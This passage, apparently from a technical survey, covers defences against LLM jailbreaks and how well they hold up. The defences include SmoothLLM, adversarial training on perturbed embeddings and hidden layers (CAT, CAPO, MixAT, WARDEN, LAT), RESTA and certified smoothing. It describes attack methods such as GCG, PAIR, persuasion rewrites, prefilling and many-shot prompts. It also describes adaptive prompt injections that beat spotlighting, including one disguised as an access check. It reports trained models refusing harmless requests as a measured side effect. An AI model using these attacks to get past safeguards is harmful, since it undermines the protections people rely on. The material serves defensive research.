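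SmoothLLM can even help the attacker. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), it raised the success of fluent prompts against Llama 3 8B from 86% to 95%. The majority vote alone could produce this rise, because if each of three copies independently resisted 14% of the time, at least two would resist only 5% of the time. The typos may also have weakened the model's refusals, as split tokens did for Vicuna. A few random characters don't remove the meaning of a fluent request, which is why *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) found that its attack still worked against SmoothLLM.

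Most of these attacks just happened not to share the weakness a defence looks for. An adaptive attacker uses the defence's reactions to improve the attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tested PAIR this way in four settings. PAIR succeeded between 12% and 98% of the time against a perplexity filter, but only 2% to 12% of the time against erase-and-check, which also made the model significantly less helpful in these tests. Erase-and-check did far worse against the trained jailbreak writer, and the gap presumably depends on how well the underlying filter recognises each attack's wording.

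Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences of several kinds and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero. Three of the 12 add text to the prompt, and two of these protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search, in which a language model proposed changes to the most promising attacks, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented the malicious steps as an access check that the model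 had to complete before doing the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help.

The third, RPO, adds an optimised string that is meant to keep the model from answering harmful requests. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets, so these figures don't measure how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. Perplexity filters looked so good in early tests because Jain and colleagues attacked them with GCG, which is bad at finding text that is both fluent and adversarial. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that search over text directly. Language models can do this while producing fluent sentences from the start.

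The computation these defences need also matters, because they run on every prompt, including harmless ones. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that many defences need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge replies, and that this model may itself need protection. The attack on the paraphraser shows that this concern is justified.

### When the prompt is not text

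A server that accepts embeddings may receive no text for a prompt filter to check. Perplexity is defined for tokens, SmoothLLM needs characters to change, and erase-and-check's guarantee does not cover vectors that match no token. If the operator first rounds each vector to the nearest token, a prompt classifier may catch a harmful request whose embeddings the attacker has moved only slightly. But it would let through vectors like those of Khashabi and colleagues, which round to unrelated, harmless text.

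A reply classifier doesn't have this problem, because the model still answers in words even when the prompt arrives as vectors. The classifier can therefore block a harmful answer to a direct embedding attack without detecting the attack. This works only where the operator controls the output. Attackers who can send vectors to a server could also optimise them to produce replies that the classifier misses, such as harmful instructions in a cipher.

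## Training a model on perturbed embeddings

Developers can train the chat model itself to answer safely while an attack perturbs its embeddings, whereas filters and paraphrasers leave the model unchanged. Researchers used this kind of training for years to make classifiers more accurate before they tried it against jailbreaks.

### FreeLB and SMART

Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings to improve a small classifier of film reviews. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, larger models trained once on general text and then fine-tuned for each task. Both groups aimed to improve accuracy rather than security.

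Their main obstacle was cost. A PGD attack with K steps needs K forward and K backward passes before the model's parameters change at all. But each backward pass can also provide the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB starts from a random perturbation δ₀, takes K steps that raise the loss, and averages the parameter gradients it collects on the way:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,X+\delta_t,\,y)$$

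Here X holds the embeddings of the text and y is the correct label. Training then updates the model once with g, so the model learns from K perturbed versions of each text. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a penalty for predictions that change when the embeddings move:

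$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_s\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

For classifiers, ℓₛ is the symmetrised KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a perturbation changes a classifier's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.08, while a change to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.88. The penalty compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation, so it doesn't use the correct label. SMART also penalises updates that change the model's predictions too much at once. It was designed to stop large models from overfitting small datasets, and it used tiny perturbations (ε = 0.00001) found with a single gradient step.

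FreeLB is still in use, though the computation it requires remains a drawback. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a logical reasoning contest. In the team's tests, FreeLB scored exactly the same as a consistency penalty that takes less computation, and the team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

### The loss for chat models

FreeLB looks for any perturbation that makes the right label less likely, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues trained chat models against attacks that aim for a particular harmful reply. Their method is continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each harmful prompt x comes with a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. The attack first looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely, with each token's embedding moving by at most ε:

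$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Training then lowers a loss with three terms:

$$L=\underbrace{-\tfrac12\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac12\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The toward term makes the safe reply more likely under attack, and the away term makes the harmful one less likely. The utility term is ordinary training on a harmless conversation, with prompt xᵤ and answer yᵤ. Without it, a model could do well on the other two terms by refusing everything.

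Suppose that under attack the safe reply has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.5. The first two terms add up to 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.46. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum becomes 0.05 − 2.30 = −2.25. Most of the improvement comes from the away term, which has no lower limit and keeps falling as the harmful reply becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate and that the model then stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore almost switch off the toward and away terms once each falls below a set threshold.

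One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 64 examples, with seven harmless conversations for every harmful prompt.
2. For each harmful prompt, look up the embeddings and run ten steps of the signed-gradient attack of Schwinn and colleagues, keeping the perturbations within their limit.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the toward and away terms. Compute the utility term on the harmless conversations, which stay unperturbed.
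4. Update the model. To save memory, only small added matrices change (a technique called LoRA), and the original weights stay frozen at 4-bit precision.

The limit ε is relative to the average length of a token embedding in the model. It was 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, and 0.1 for Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, although an appendix gives 0.3 for the last two.

CAT perturbs embeddings because this is faster than searching for tokens. An earlier method, R2D2, trains on suffixes of real tokens that it finds with GCG. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. The difference in total compute also depends on each method's number of training steps and batch size.

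### CAPO and the missing utility data

Training on harmless conversations can shift a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore designed a second method, CAPO, that uses only the harmful prompts and their two replies. It builds on preference training, in which a model learns to favour one reply over another. CAPO measures how much the model's preference for the safe reply has grown since training began:

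$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

Here θ₀ stands for the original model, which receives the prompt without the attack. Perturbing its input as well made training unstable. The loss is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. Suppose the original model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.4. Suppose also that the current model, under attack, gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Then h is −1.1 and the loss is 9.6. If training changes the probabilities under attack to 0.6 and 0.16, h is about 2 and the loss is almost zero.

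Unlike CAT's away term, this loss has a minimum, at h = 2. Beyond that point, making the harmful reply even less likely raises the loss, so training does not push the model further from the original. This lets CAPO train without utility data, although nothing in its loss directly protects the answers to harmless requests.

### Tests on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the percentage success rates of three text attacks and the percentage of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

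| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
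| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 40 or 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

(The paper gives both figures for PAIR against R2D2, 40% in the text and 60% in an appendix. The 99% for Zephyr must also be slightly off, since it isn't a possible share of 40.)

The main finding is that models trained only on perturbed embeddings resisted GCG's text suffixes much better than before. The attacks during training were necessary for this improvement. When the researchers ran CAPO's preference training on Gemma without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Attacking each example with one large gradient step instead of ten worked about as well as the full method.

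Protection against PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent prose, was much less consistent. CAT made no difference on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. On Zephyr, PAIR's results varied too much between runs for a single score on 40 requests to rank CAT against R2D2. In the original test, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and at least 40% against R2D2. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) attacked the published versions of the same two models and found the reverse, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. When they ran PAIR against the CAT model twice more, it succeeded 17.5% and 5% of the time.

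A prompt filled with 64 examples of compliant answers still broke the CAPO-trained Phi-3-mini 17.5% of the time, despite its zeros against other attacks. Embedding attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation broke every model, so none of this training stops someone who runs the model and can choose its input vectors freely.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could replace GCG in evaluations. The correlation appears to rest on four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO at different settings. With four points, a correlation r has a p-value of exactly 1 − |r|, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits four points but not three or five. The result suggests that settings which help against one attack on Gemma also help against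 the other, but it is weak evidence about other models or attacks.

### Refusing harmless requests

Chat models take input in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Researchers usually include the template in safety tests but leave it out of multiple-choice knowledge tests. A model that refuses nearly everything in conversation can therefore still score well on usefulness.

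Xhonneux and colleagues put the template back and asked the models 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Zephyr refused none of them before adversarial training, 217 after CAT and 308 after R2D2. The other CAT models they give figures for each refused between 5 and 20.

Part of the problem is that the harmful requests in the training data are mostly blunt commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but complied with a polite request for them. So it had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. When the researchers rephrased the HarmBench requests politely, without any other attack, the requests succeeded 12.5% of the time against R2D2. For models trained with CAT, the rate was 0% on Zephyr and 15% on Mistral.

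CAT also lowered all five models' scores on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversational replies out of 10, by between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

### A theory with linear transformers

It isn't obvious why CAT works against text attacks, because its training examples don't correspond to any text, and a small ball around a prompt's embeddings doesn't contain the embeddings of the prompt with a suffix added. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, April 2026) offers an explanation for a much simpler kind of model.

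The model learns from examples in its prompt. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query is 4, it should output 12, because the rule is to multiply by 3. In general, each prompt contains N examples of a linear rule y = w·x, with a new w for each prompt. The model is a linear transformer, here a single attention layer without the softmax. A learned matrix W turns each x into an embedding.

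During training, the adversary moves the embedding of every example by up to ε. During testing, the adversary changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ, which plays the part of an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error R under this second attack satisfies

$$R\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

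where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions. The radius ε appears only in the denominator, so perturbing embeddings more in training lowers the bound on the error from an attack on the inputs.

The singular values of W matter because a large one raises the numerator and a very small one shrinks the denominator. If W has two singular values, both 1, the fraction without the factor containing M and ρ is 2 for ε = 0 and 1 for ε = 1. If they are 2 and 0.5 instead, it is 257 for ε = 0 and about 15 for ε = 1.

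This falls far short of explaining CAT in real chat models. Because of the fourth power, ε matters only when it is at least roughly as large as the smallest singular value. If that value is 1, ε = 0.05, the radius in Fu and Wang's experiments, lowers the fraction by less than 0.001%. The proof also assumes that the model minimises an upper bound on the training loss rather than the loss itself, starts from special weights, and has embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. A falling upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error falls.

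The constant term also hides a loss of usefulness. For a fixed W, the trained model's answer, as given by the formula, shrinks toward zero as ε grows. A model that answers 0 to every prompt can't be misled by a suffix, but it is as useless as a chat model that refuses everything. The bound doesn't penalise this, because the constant is large enough to cover the error of always answering 0.

### Evening out the singular values

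Fu and Wang turned their bound into a change to CAT. Their variant, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values around their mean σ̄:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests, and averaged each attack's success over five attempts per request. GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a version of AutoDAN by Zhu and colleagues add optimised suffixes, while DeepInception and PAIR rewrite the whole request. To measure usefulness, they had a Llama 3 model judge how often the tested models' answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model, and corrected the win rate for answer length. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. All figures are in percent.

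| Model | Training | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN (Zhu) | GCQ | BEAST | GCG | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | None | 64.4 | 39.8 | 14.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 76.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | CAT | 7.8 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 36.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | ER-CAT | 16.0 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 56.0 | 49.8 | 43.0 | 69.8 | 65.8 | 74.6 | 91.0 |
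| Mistral 7B | CAT | 12.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | ER-CAT | 16.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 24.2 | 30.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 18.2 | 41.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 13.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 67.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | ER-CAT | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 41.8 | 37.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 86.0 |
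| Llama 3.1 8B | CAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ER-CAT | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 46.2 | 58.5 | 15.6 | 59.8 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAT | 15.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ER-CAT | 13.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 21.0 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 37.2 | 41.8 | 64.0 |
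| Gemma 2B | CAT | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2B | ER-CAT | 3.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 40.4 |

CAT lowered the success rate of every attack on every model, except GCQ on Llama 2. But it reduced the usefulness of the models much more than multiple-choice tests suggest. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, CAT lowered Mistral's MMLU score by less than four points. Here the win rate of a later Mistral fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. The two studies trained different parts of the model with different settings, so the second model may simply be worse. Still, picking the right option from a list is much easier than writing a good answer, which is what people mostly want.

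ER-CAT looks best on Vicuna, where it kept a win rate of 65.1% compared with CAT's 36.7%, although PAIR succeeded twice as often as it did against CAT. On Llama 2, ER-CAT resisted all six attacks better than CAT, and its win rate was less than two points lower. On Llama 3.1, it did clearly worse than CAT, with a win rate of 29.7% compared with 45.7%. Overall, it was more useful than CAT on two models and less useful on four.

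Even the gains are hard to attribute to the singular values. ER-CAT gave the toward and away terms a weight of 0.1, while CAT gave them 0.5. A lower weight on safety could by itself preserve usefulness, and Fu and Wang didn't test the lower weight without the penalty. When they varied β between 0.2 and 1 on Vicuna and Qwen, neither the win rate nor the attack success followed a steady trend. They suspect that their optimiser rescales the gradients, which cancels much of the change in β.

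### Perturbing real jailbreaks

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues argue that perturbed embeddings of plain requests cover too few of the attacks that people can write. Their method, MixAT, first replaces the request x with a persuasive rewriting x′ and then perturbs the embeddings of that:

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{E(x')+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

The rewritings ℛ(x) come from PAP, an attack that uses 40 persuasion strategies. They take little compute to produce, because a language model can write them without any search. By default, half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones. The loss has the same three terms as CAT's.

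The researchers tried seven attacks on 40 HarmBench requests and counted how many requests fell to at least one. This is a harder test than averaging the attacks' success rates, because different attacks tend to succeed on different requests. They also tested for excessive refusals by counting how many of 250 harmless XSTest requests the model answered. The table shows the percentages for Zephyr 7B.

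| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Rewritings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Rewritings and CAT in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
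| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

CAT protected well against GCG but badly against persuasion, while training on rewritings alone protected well against persuasion but badly against GCG. With either method, at least one attack succeeded on at least 70% of requests. The best evidence for combining them comes from a comparison that used the same short training schedule. When the model was trained only on perturbed plain requests, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests. When a tenth of the training batches used rewritten requests, this dropped to 22.5%.

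Updating the attacks as the model changes also matters. When the researchers computed all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded roughly doubled on both Zephyr and Llama 3 8B.

The larger models followed the same pattern. On Qwen2.5 32B, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT. But after MixAT the model answered only 47.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 98.8% before adversarial training. A chat model that refuses half of such requests would probably be hard to sell. The share of harmless requests answered also varies by chance. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr that differed only in their random seed gave 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%.

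Two of the seven attacks, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to rephrase requests, so their prompts resemble the rewritings that MixAT trains on. MixAT's good results against these two may not extend to other kinds of jailbreaks. Training MixAT on Zephyr cost about $11, less than the $20 for CAT, because it ran for fewer steps. Adding GCG suffixes raised MixAT's cost to about $80, while R2D2 cost about $192.

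### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

All these methods average the adversarial loss over the examples in a batch, so a few examples on which the attack still works can get lost among many on which it fails. In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, proposed WARDEN, which replaces the average. It looks for the weighting of the examples that makes the total loss worst, but allows only weightings whose KL divergence from equal weights is at most r. This turns out to be the same as minimising

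$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right\}$$

where Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i and κ is a small constant that keeps the computation stable. In each update, an example then counts in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/(λ+κ)). Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. An average gives the last one a weight of 25%. With λ + κ = 10 its weight is 29%, and with λ + κ = 1 it is 71%.

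Developers can add WARDEN to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without changing anything else. One version learns λ along with the model, and another recomputes the best λ at every step. The tests used 40 requests and four kinds of attack: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral 7B, adding the recomputed version to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 95%. With a fixed λ, the average attack success rate was 53.6%, worse than with CAPO alone, so the method depends on adjusting λ during training.

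Elsewhere, some of the added safety came from the model refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On Zephyr, WARDEN cut the success rate against CAPO from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3 8B with CAT, the learned version reached 0% attack success, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. The gains on MixAT were small because average attack success rates were already between 1% and 3%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues did not test PAIR, the attack against which CAT had done worst, and they acknowledge that reweighting the training examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

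### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation to a model's hidden states, which can be later in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat token embeddings as the first of these states. They wanted to protect a model against failures that its developers hadn't foreseen, so their attack made the right output less likely without targeting a particular harmful reply. Hidden states hold more abstract information than token embeddings, and the hope is that one perturbation there can stand in for many different inputs.

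Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. Split the model into a first part f, which produces hidden states, and a second part g, which turns them into a reply. The attack and the training then solve

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\,L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

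where ŷ is again the harmful reply and y the safe one. The researchers perturb only the positions of the prompt. They found that attacking several layers together usually worked better than attacking one, and chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit. They combined this with attacks on the token embeddings. To preserve the model's usefulness, they penalised changes in its predictions on ordinary conversations.

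The table shows results for Llama 3 8B in percent. "Refusal training" uses the same kinds of safe and harmful replies but no attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and the version tested here also adds a GCG suffix.

| Training | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
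|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With embedding attacks and LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Refusal training accounted for much of the drop in successful attacks, and adding attacks during training stopped most of the rest. The side effects were modest, with MMLU falling from 63.8% to 61.3% and almost no extra refusals of harmless requests. But the table has no row for embedding attacks without LAT, so it doesn't show how much attacking the hidden layers added. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand. They also warn that in some cases most of the replies their judge marked as harmful may have been safe, so the true attack success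 rates could be lower.

The same training made backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour, easier to remove, even when the developers didn't know the trigger. It also made unlearned knowledge harder to bring back with further training.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the results on jailbreaks. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues tested the published Llama 3 model and found that at least one of their seven attacks succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 82.5% for CAT. When they trained their own version with the published code, the figure was 67.5%. On Zephyr, at least one attack still succeeded on 52.5% of requests against their most robust version. That version's MMLU score dropped from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

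## Defences that smooth, check or disrupt representations

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, which sometimes makes the model much less useful. Some other defences leave the weights unchanged and add noise to each prompt's vectors, or check those vectors for signs of an attack. Circuit breaking, another kind of training, makes a model garble its hidden states when it starts to produce harmful text.

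### Voting on noisy embeddings

SmoothLLM votes over copies of a prompt that contain random typos. RESTA, the defence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, adds the noise to the embeddings instead:

1. It embeds the prompt, makes ten copies and adds different noise to the user's part of each. The system message and the chat template stay unchanged.
2. The model predicts the next token for every copy, and the most common prediction becomes the next token of the reply.
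3. RESTA appends this token, without noise, to all ten copies and repeats the vote until the reply has 20 tokens.
4. The model writes the rest normally, from the original embeddings and the 20 tokens.

RESTA smooths only the opening of a reply. This saves computation, and a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The copies vote on each token during smoothing, and all of them continue from the winner. If six copies predict "Sorry" and four predict "Sure", all ten continue from "Sorry". Unlike SmoothLLM, RESTA needs no judge.

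The researchers tried four kinds of noise. The simplest is ordinary Gaussian noise in every dimension. Another, called hard directional noise, changes only an embedding's length:

$$e' = e + z\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_2},\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

If e is (3, 4) and z is 0.5, the result is (3.3, 4.4). The idea is that an embedding's direction carries much of its meaning, so noise along that direction should harm the request less.

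The table shows results for Vicuna 13B, in percent. "Typos with RESTA's voting" replaces the embedding noise with random changes to characters. The random search attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by trial and error. The win rate compares answers to harmless instructions with a stored set of answers.

| Attack | Defence | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94 | 61.5 |
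| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7 | 27.8 |
| GCG | Typos with RESTA's voting | 44 | 47.5 |
| GCG | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | 57.7 |
| GCG | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 50.3 |
| PAIR | None | 84.1 | 61.5 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8 | 27.8 |
| PAIR | Typos with RESTA's voting | 63.4 | 46.1 |
| PAIR | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50 | 60.5 |
| PAIR | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4 | 50.3 |
| Random search | None | 96 | 61.5 |
| Random search | SmoothLLM | 68 | 27.8 |
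| Random search | Typos with RESTA's voting | 73 | 41.5 |
| Random search | RESTA | 44 | 59.2 |

RESTA beat the version with typos on every attack, so the embedding noise accounts for much of its success. But the noise harms the model's answers more than the win rate shows. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions such as a word count, the score fell from 47% without the defence to 27.5% with RESTA at σ = 1.0. The researchers also chose the type and size of the noise separately for each attack, while an operator has to choose one setting without knowing which attack will come.

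All the attacks were saved prompts that other researchers had optimised against the undefended model. Nobody tried to find prompts that survive the noise, and nobody attacked the embeddings directly.

Dubey and colleagues found that noise can also make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. If the model complies with most noisy copies of a harmful request, a majority vote makes compliance more likely. The tests of RESTA used jailbreaks and harmless instructions, not plain harmful requests, so they could have missed this effect. They also used different models from Dubey and colleagues, and often different kinds of noise, so the effect may not occur with RESTA.

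### What a radius certifies

RESTA adapts randomised smoothing, a defence for classifiers that comes with a proof. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability of that label under the noise, and suppose it is above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the answer, where

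$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.128.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The shift does the most damage if the boundary between labels is flat and at a right angle to δ, and p then falls to

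$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves the label with a probability of at least 0.61. At length 0.128, this lower bound falls to one half, so the guarantee no longer holds.

An operator has to estimate p from samples. If ten noisy copies all agree, we can be 95% confident only that p is at least 0.74, which gives a radius of 0.065. If 1,000 copies agree, the bound on p rises to 0.997 and the radius to 0.275.

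For a prompt, R limits the length of the vector formed by joining all the tokens' perturbations. If R is 0.128, an attacker who moves each of 16 tokens equally stays within R only by moving each one 0.032 or less. Swapping one word usually moves its embedding much further, for example by 1.41 if the old and new embeddings are unit vectors at right angles.

More noise would enlarge the radius, but even at σ = 0.1 the noise is much larger than the embedding. With 4,096 dimensions, the noise on each token typically has a length of 6.4, while the embedding has a length of 1. Certifying a single swap with p = 0.99 would require σ = 0.61 and noise about 39 times as long as the embedding, which would make the prompt almost unreadable to the model.

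The certificate also guarantees only that the decision stays the same throughout the ball, so a filter that wrongly passes a harmful request will also pass every perturbed version of it within the ball.

RESTA has no certificate. The formula doesn't apply to noise that only changes an embedding's length, ten copies are too few to certify much, and after the first 20 tokens the model works from the attacker's original vectors.

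### Bounds for lists of substitutes

Interval bounds certify a list of permitted word swaps instead of a ball. For each word, the method takes the embeddings of the word and its substitutes and finds the smallest box that contains them all. It then calculates how high and how low each number inside the network can go. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, a box with centre c and half-widths r becomes

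$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. If the correct label still wins in the worst case, no combination of permitted swaps can change the answer.

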